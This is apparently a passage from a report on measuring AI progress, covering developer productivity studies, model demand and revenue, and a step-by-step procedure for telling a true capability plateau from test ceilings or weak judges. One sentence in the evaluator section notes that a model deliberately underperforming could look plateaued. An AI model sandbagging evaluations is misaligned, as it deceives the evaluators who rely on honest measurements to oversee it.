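Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the gains at stages closer to the customer. They used public records from GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, and Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. They compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI with similarly active ones from a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside a person, and agents that work alone.

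| Measure of output | Multiple of the level before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files touched | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Part of the drop occurs because the rows count different things. A program can have more lines without being more useful, and a release can contain more improvements than it used to. The smallest estimates are also somewhat uncertain. By the same method, developers who adopted Docker, a programming tool that doesn't use AI, made 23% more commits. This may be because people adopt new tools when they are about to be busy.

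Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, such as reviewing code or preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one input is a poor replacement for the other. If the two inputs have equal weight and human effort stays fixed, a stage's output is

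*Y* = (½ *X*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

where *X* is what arrives from the previous stage, and both *X* and *Y* were 1 before AI. If *X* rises to 2.8, *Y* rises to 1.24. After a second stage of the same kind, only 1.10 is left. If *X* rises to 10 instead, the first stage produces 1.26, which is nearly the most it could ever produce. As with Amdahl's law, speeding up only the code-writing would soon add almost nothing to the final output.

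The gains shrank again when the software reached the public. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose clearly on the first three, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them; the data can't show which. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the value.

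These figures all compare AI with no AI, but the study also has some evidence about better models. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. GitHub's autocomplete kept the same model throughout the comparable period in 2022, and its effect did not rise after the initial spike. Willison (2026) similarly thought Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were only incrementally better but good enough to solve much harder coding problems. However, the study's data end in December 2025, about a month after Opus 4.5 came out, and commits are an early stage at which the gains are still large.

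### What buyers choose

People who pay for models usually move to better ones quickly. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) examined releases on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. Use of a better model jumped on release and settled within a few weeks. A new version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet mainly took users from the older version, while use of Google's Gemini 2.5 grew without an obvious fall in demand for other models. This suggests Gemini attracted new work, although OpenRouter was growing anyway.

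Better models also seem to change what people ask for. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, by Melas-Kyriazi, describes a study of developers at 500 companies that use Cursor. According to Demirer and colleagues, weekly messages to Cursor's agents rose by 44% after the releases of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, mostly on more complex tasks. The increase is evidence that users had a use for more capability. But the number of messages measures effort rather than results, and Cursor makes money when people use it more.

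Most buyers do not simply choose the cheapest model that can do the job. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open-source models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same measured intelligence. Yet open-source models account for less than 30% of the text processed, according to their finding quoted in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. A later version of the study, quoted in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, reports that the median intelligence score of models in use, weighted by the amount of text, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. Some of that rise would have happened even if buyers did not care about quality, because the available models were improving.

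The 90% price gap is between models with equal scores, so it doesn't measure the value of extra capability. Buyers must be paying for something else, such as reliability that the tests miss, data protection, or not having to switch. To price capability itself, we would need to know how much more buyers pay for the best model than for the second best when everything else is the same.

An average premium would also hide large differences between buyers. *State of AI* (2026), which covers 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, finds that companies pay high prices for critical tasks while hobbyists look for cheap models. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, predicts the same division from theory. Raffel's taco cook and a company with a hard programming problem can both be acting sensibly, and total market spending won't show how many buyers of each kind there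 are.

### Revenue, earnings and money as a measure

*OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026, Axios reported a figure near $70 billion from unnamed sources. These figures are unaudited, and the last is especially uncertain. If they are roughly right, customers find AI valuable, but revenue can grow without better models if more people adopt AI or existing users do more with it.

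Figures from the companies that use AI are much less dramatic. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* cites Census figures showing that adoption among American firms rose from 18% to 22% in eight months.

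McKinsey's 37% is a share of firms, so it would stay the same if those firms' gains doubled. Gains can also reach customers without showing up in earnings. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs by the same amount and competition forces prices down to match, no firm's profits rise.

Despite these problems, there is a good argument that money is the least bad measure of AI progress. Nobody knows what another ten points on a capability index is worth, but the price a customer will pay for an upgrade directly measures its value to them. Money also covers work that no benchmark tests, and benchmark designers don't choose its units.

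Spending measures the value of capability to particular buyers in a particular market, not capability itself. Competition can push the price far below that value. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. If customers buy 1,000 tasks at $1 each, then buy 5,000 when the price falls to 10 cents, revenue halves even though they get five times as much done. Investors may also subsidize prices that don't cover costs, in which case high sales partly reflect the subsidy.

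The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence of AI's value, partly because it used an AI model to estimate the salaries and partly because employers, not employees, receive much of the value.

### Why large gains might look small

Weak effects on output and earnings could mean that extra capability is worth very little, but they could also have at least three other explanations.

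Slow adoption fits the Census figures, and firms may also need time to learn how to use AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers were producing 1.51 times as many pull requests three months after adopting AI and 1.99 times as many after nine. But slow adoption can't explain the weak effect on releases in Demirer's data, because all those developers had already adopted the tools. Bottlenecks are a more convincing explanation for that effect. At the company in He's study, for example, reviewers were overloaded.

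People may also take some of the gain as easier work. A developer who would hate to give up AI, but finishes hardly any more tasks with it, might have a more pleasant job. This fits the reluctance of METR's volunteers to give up AI. It fits less well with the company in He's study, where developers were active about one more day a month and off-hours activity rose from 7% to 11%.

The evidence that better models add little value is strongest for users with easy tasks, whom these studies mostly leave out. Programmers were still switching models and attempting harder work in late 2025, so they, at least, were probably still benefiting from better models. New apps were little used, which is a reason to doubt that the public gained as much as programmers did.

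### Changing only the model

A more direct way to measure the value of a better model is to change only the model inside a product. The researcher gives each user the old or new model at random, without telling them which, and compares what the two groups achieve. Any difference would come from the model, not from a redesigned app or more eager users.

Two experiments by the economist Ali Merali come close to measuring the value of better models. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) gave 300 professional translators one of 13 models or no AI. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train the model made them 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. Lower-skilled translators gained four times as much as higher-skilled ones.

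*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) repeated this with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Participants used the same website with one of 13 models, or worked without AI, on tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Having a model raised basic earnings per minute by 81%, which implies roughly 45% less time per task. Each additional year of model progress cut the time by only about 8%, or around two minutes.

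Even the 8% may be too high. Merali dated each model by the number of months since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and gave people without AI a value of zero. If the calculation includes people without AI, part of the apparent benefit of newer models is the benefit of having any AI.

On analytical tasks, the best models working alone averaged more than 6 out of 7 for quality, while people without AI averaged 3.52. People with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used. They improved the weak models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse.

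Participants earned $15 for an acceptable answer and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more, so most would have earned more by handing in the best models' work unchanged. They may not have recognised how good it was, or they may have prompted the models less well than Merali did. In either case, they did not produce better work with better models.

These trials can't show how much value the models of 2026 add in normal jobs. The second trial used short, fixed tasks and models with little access to tools. Fixed tasks prevent people from using a better model to attempt something new, and the Cursor study suggests that much of the benefit comes from doing so.

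Companies that sell AI products could run better trials by giving a random half of their customers the newer model for several months. They would have to let people choose their own work, then measure the value of that work as well as its quantity. They would also need to check that the product suits both models. The surrounding software can limit a model's performance, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, so changing only the model could make a much better one look only slightly better.

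## How an evaluator can tell a true plateau from the alternatives

When a new model scores the same as the one before it, an evaluator can look for evidence that would differ depending on which of the four explanations is true. The table shows what to expect if each explanation alone were true.

| Observation | True plateau | Test ceiling | Limited judges | Flattening value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
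| Harder questions with sound answer keys | Tie | Newer model ahead | Newer model ahead | Newer model ahead |
| Head-to-head contests with a clear winner | Tie | Newer model wins more | Newer model wins more | Newer model wins more |
| Expert and lay judges, on demanding work | Both see a tie | Both see a difference | Only experts see a difference | Both see a difference |
| Scores with no upper limit | Tie | Newer model ahead | Newer model ahead | Newer model ahead |
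| Newer model swapped into a fixed product | Same results | Better results | Better results, which users may not notice | Better work, worth little more to users |

Only a true plateau should produce a tie in every row, so one clear win for the newer model rules out a plateau in that kind of work. A single tie is weaker evidence, because faulty questions, small samples or a poor set-up can also produce one. A plateau becomes believable when models tie on valid tests with enough questions, and when the testers have drawn out each model's best performance (called elicitation).

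Real cases can be harder to classify than those in the table. A test can become too easy to measure further improvement at the same time as users stop having a use for it. If the work is also too advanced for experts to judge, experts and lay judges will both see a tie, as they would in a true plateau. A company that switches to a new model and sees no extra value can't tell from that alone whether the model is no better or its customers don't need the improvement.

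A reasonable procedure starts with the cheap checks, since a mistake in those would carry over into everything that follows.

1. Work out the margin of error, because chance can create a tie or hide one.
2. Audit the questions that the models fail. If those are faulty, the models may already have the highest possible score.
3. Give both models the same tools and enough computing to do their best. Otherwise the result may reflect the set-up.
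4. Add harder questions, and run the old models on them too, so that there is something to compare the new model with.
5. Compare the models' work directly, because two correct answers can differ in quality.
6. Use tasks whose scores have no maximum, so that progress can't run out of room.
7. Try both models on fresh batches of problems with no published solution, which neither can have memorised.

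If the newer model outperforms the older one but users don't seem to care, randomly assigning users to one model or the other can show whether the improvement is worth anything to them. A model that deliberately underperforms could appear to have plateaued at every step of the evaluation.

### Checking the scores that already exist

Models don't solve the same problems every time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the same 48 problems, one through the web app and one through the programming interface. The model solved six problems in each run and eight in total, so it solved only four both times. Repeating each problem helps evaluators account for this variation. The protocol in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), which covers a collection of unsolved problems, gives each model four runs per problem.

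An audit of failures misses questions that are too lenient, so the evaluator should also check a random sample of the questions the models got right.

Elicitation is hard to equalise. Ho and colleagues note that the scores they collected from outside sources generally come from different set-ups for different models. A change in set-up can also alter the results of a single model. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, fitted a line that predicts a model's score on GPQA's science questions from its score on SWE-bench Verified's programming tasks. When GPT-5.4 had more computing power to answer with, its position relative to that line moved by 7.8 percentage points, without retraining.

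Giving two models "the same budget" can also mean giving them equal time, equal text or equal money. Under a spending cap, a model that costs twice as much per word can write only half as much. A tie at one budget may not hold at another. Suppose an old model and a new one both solve 30% of a set of tasks at $10 per task, but at $100 per task the old one solves 32% and the new one 45%. An evaluator who tested only at $10 would miss the improvement.

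The harness can change a score by tens of points, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. But nobody knows how much testing effort is enough. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) treats it as an open question whether models could do any task if they thought for long enough, and says that experiments tend to show logarithmic gains at best. It adds that tests before release can't set an upper bound on capability if a model improves through repeated attempts. When Epoch tested this, models that replayed a long board game showed little or no sign of learning from it. So the practical goal is to raise the budget until both models' scores stop changing or the money runs out, and to report which happened.

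### Harder questions, with old models as anchors

The evaluator can run a still older model on the new questions, alongside the two being compared, to check the test itself. If the test shows a large gap between two generations that everyone agrees were different, it would probably also have shown a gap of that size between the two newer models, had there been one.

Epoch AI has a method for writing harder tests. Classic benchmarks use only text, are easy to grade, contain short tasks, and cover things that human experts do better than AI. Dropping any one of these features gives a new kind of test, for example one with pictures, but these tests take more time and money to make.

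An evaluator can also compare the same models on a different subject. Amin found that the five best coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, while their scores on GPQA, a science test, spanned 9.1 points. The coding test has known flaws and may have missed real differences between the models, but this comparison is weaker evidence of that than it looks. Picking the five best coders almost guarantees that their coding scores will be close, but not that their science scores will be. Most of the scores were also reported by the companies themselves.

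### Telling correct answers apart

Direct comparison works best when the result doesn't depend on opinion. For example, two models can each write a program to play a game, and the programs can play each other, as chess engines do. Most work doesn't allow this, but the record of how a model reached its answer may still be informative.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested whether a new model's capability can be estimated from how it solves easy questions. The researchers grouped models by half-year of release and used each group as the known reference for the next. A question counted as easy if the three most capable reference models all got it right. The estimation methods were given only transcripts in which a model had solved an easy question, including its visible reasoning and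 any tool use. The researchers then used the harder questions to measure how capable the new models were. Their main results cover 16 new models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

Pairwise judging worked best. A reference model acted as judge, read two correct transcripts, and had to pick the one from the more capable model. It saw every pair in both orders. The researchers also had it judge pairs of reference models, whose capabilities they already knew, to learn how closely its preferences followed capability:

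log odds of preferring model 1 = *k* × (capability of model 1 − capability of model 2)

Suppose *k* is 1 and the judge prefers a new model to an old one 75% of the time. The odds are three to one, and the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1, so the new model's estimated capability is about 1.1 units higher. The real estimates combine many such comparisons and give more weight to benchmarks where the judge had been more reliable.

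The mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only scores. In units of capability, the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5. The researchers also tried rating transcripts one at a time and predicting from features such as length, but neither method clearly beat the baseline once they allowed for uncertainty.

The baseline is easy to beat, however. Scores can't separate models that answer everything correctly, so the baseline gives each new model the average capability of the previous half-year's models. This in effect assumes no progress, so anyone who expected newer models to be better would have done well against it. In coding, the judge's error for early 2026 was 0.11, but by the study's estimates the eight models were so alike that assigning each one the group's average would have worked about as well. For late 2025, that method would have given an error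 of about 0.6, compared with the judge's 0.17, so the judge was telling those models apart.

The failures matter more to someone investigating a plateau. Judges from late 2024 placed the mathematical capability of the first reasoning models of early 2025 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. Across all eight models of that period, the judge's error in mathematics was 3.97, worse than the 3.41 from assuming no progress. An evaluator who relied on the judge would probably have reported a plateau while capability was rising sharply. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts only roughly halved the error for the reasoning models. Pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of ten back-tests in mathematics and science.

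The method's advantage also shrinks when every model solves every question on a test. In the main experiment, some of the new models still failed some of the easy questions. When the researchers kept only questions that every model had solved, the error reduction fell from 5.3-fold to about twofold, and in science the judge did slightly worse than the baseline. The advantage held up better in coding and cybersecurity, perhaps because models leave a longer record of their work when they use tools.

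It isn't entirely clear what the judge rewards. In one published example, two models correctly answered a physics question, and the judge preferred the answer with a full derivation without mentioning that the derivation contained a mistake. Collecting more transcripts doesn't necessarily reduce this kind of bias, and in a couple of cases the error grew as the researchers added questions.

Pairwise judging costs $55 to $105 for each half-year's models, which is cheap enough to try first. It needs strong, recent reference models. When companies hid their models' reasoning, its error rose three- to fourfold in every domain except mathematics, though it still beat the baseline on all six closed models that the researchers tried in coding. If a well-calibrated judge clearly prefers the newer model, that is a good reason to pay for harder questions, but the evaluator learns very little if the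 judge has no preference.

### Scores with no maximum

Anthropic gives its models code that trains an AI system and asks them to make the code run faster. It reports that the best speed-up was about threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026.

Whether the models appear to be near a plateau here depends on the unit. If the original code took 100 minutes, a threefold speed-up cuts it to 33 minutes and a 52-fold speed-up to just under two. The share of time saved rises from 67% to 98%, so even a perfect successor could add only two points. But the speed-up still has plenty of room to grow, at least until the code reaches the limits of the hardware.

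If the figures are right, this is strong evidence against a plateau in that kind of programming. But Anthropic designed the task, ran it and published the results, and its models may have had practice on similar code. The figures are also a poor measure of the rate of progress, because a single clever trick can make a program ten times faster. An outside evaluator could run both models on a new program that neither Anthropic nor the models have seen, then repeat the test on several others in case one trick explains the whole speedup.

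### Unpublished and unsolved problems

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians set AI systems problems that came up in their own research. They have solved the problems but not published the solutions, so no model can have read them. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released the first ten questions in *First Proof* in February 2026, with the answers encrypted. They set no enforceable rules and did no formal grading. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that in the organisers' own trials, public AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten questions, but only two held up. OpenAI thought at least six proofs from an unreleased model were probably right, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of them.

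The next batch was much closer to a proper test. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems themselves: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from academic teams. Each had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty mathematicians refereed the proofs without knowing which system had written them, and at least two read each proof. Between them, the systems solved seven of the ten problems, but none made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. The referees often found that a proof covered routine steps meticulously but glossed over the hardest one, the sort of flaw a lay judge would miss.

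*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the results of the third batch, whose solutions came out in October.

| System | Problems solved, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | 4 |
| Siege (uses Claude Opus 5.5) | 3 |
| Humanize (open-weight) | 0 |

We can't conclude that Astra alone now matches what four systems achieved together in June, because the problems were different and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did not take the October test. The numbers are also small, and Siege did not submit answers to five problems.

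Comparisons between batches can also mislead because of how the organisers choose problems. Before choosing the June problems, they tried candidates on several leading models, and none of those models solved any of the final ten. If the organisers keep screening problems with the latest public models, each batch will get harder as models improve, and scores could stay level for years while capability rises. Evaluators can correct for this by running an older model on every new batch. For First Proof, already busy referees would then have to check ten more proofs per batch.

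Epoch AI instead keeps its problems fixed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 conjectures associated with Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who maintains the standard catalogue of Erdős problems, picked from 652 problems the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so the test needs no answer key or referees. Every model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time.

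Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. On its own, this difference could easily be luck, because if Astra and Sol were equally good, two solutions would both come from the same model about half the time.

Epoch's extra attempts with Astra are more convincing. Astra solved one of its two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, always for less than $300. This suggests that its two successes were not flukes, although it isn't a controlled comparison, because the set-up varied and the other models had only one try each. Repeating those problems with the older models would be a cheap way to confirm the difference. With bigger budgets, Astra solved three more problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000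 for the benchmark run.

Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both scored 0%, but this doesn't suggest a plateau, because a test that is too hard hides progress just as well as one that is too easy. A model with a 4% chance of solving each problem would still have about a 6% chance of solving none of the 68. Requiring proofs in Lean makes the test even harder. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's conjectures, its proof took 18 pages, and a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. A model could therefore get much better at finding proofs without scoring any higher.

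Sets like this also become less useful as their problems are solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Epoch plans to remove any problem solved before a later model's training data ends, and to compare all the models on the rest. This keeps the later model from benefiting from memorised solutions, but it also removes the problems that older models solved. Astra's benchmark score on the remaining problems would be zero because every problem it had solved would be gone, so a later model that was no better might look like an improvement if it solved one by luck. Epoch has partly guarded against this by making 172 attempts with Astra at the problems it never solved.

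Many of the 17 solutions came from OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who thinks people should treat claims that a single agent solved these problems in one go as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. Even if every proof is right, we can't tell from a list of solved problems whether the previous model would have solved them too. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) addresses the related problem of hand-picked successes by testing models on randomly drawn conjectures.

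### Two models that both score 96%

Suppose a company's new model and its predecessor both score 96% on a test of 500 questions, and users say they can't see any difference.

The margin of error on the gap is about 2.4 points, so the tie is compatible with a large improvement. The new model's true success rate could be 97.2% and the old one's 94.8%, in which case the new model makes just over half as many mistakes.

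Next, the evaluator reads the questions that the models failed. Each model missed 20, and 16 of those are the same. Fifteen of the shared ones have wrong answer keys, so a model that answered every question correctly would score 97%. On the questions with correct keys, both models score 99%. The test is therefore nearly useless for comparing these two models, and the evaluator doesn't yet know whether capability has risen.

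The evaluator now gives both models the same tools, tries several budgets, and writes 400 harder questions without checking which ones either model fails. The evaluator also runs a model from two generations back on the new test. That older model scores 30% and the predecessor scores 45%. The margin of error on a gap between two models is about 7 points, so the test can clearly detect progress of the usual size.

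If the new model scores 57%, capability has risen, and scores on the old test were too close to the maximum to show it. If it scores 46%, the question is still open, because the true gain could be as large as 8 points, more than half of the previous generation's. With 4,000 questions, the margin would fall to about 2 points, so a score of 46% would mean a gain of at most about 3 points, a fifth of the previous one. A plateau would then start to look likely.

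The remaining steps could lead to any of these verdicts:

| What the evaluator finds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The new model scores 57% on the 400 harder questions | The old test had reached its ceiling |
| In 400 comparisons of research reports, specialists prefer the new model's work 60% of the time and lay judges 50% | Lay judges can't see the improvement |
| The new model scores 57%, but in a large model-swap trial customers get no more value from it | The improvement is worth little to those customers |
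| The models tie on 4,000 harder questions, in contests, on open-ended tasks and with specialists, at every budget | True plateau in the work tested |
| The new model scores 46% on the 400 harder questions, and nobody runs further tests | Open, because the margin is too wide |
| Neither model solves any of a batch of unsolved problems | Open, because the batch may be too hard for both |
| Specialists are evenly split on work that they can't check | Open until someone can measure the outcomes |

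The verdict can differ from one kind of work to another. If the new model gains 12 points in mathematics but lawyers can't choose between the two models' legal memos, the evaluator has found progress in mathematics but still needs to find out whether those lawyers can tell a good memo from a slightly better one, perhaps by planting a few subtle errors and counting how many they catch.
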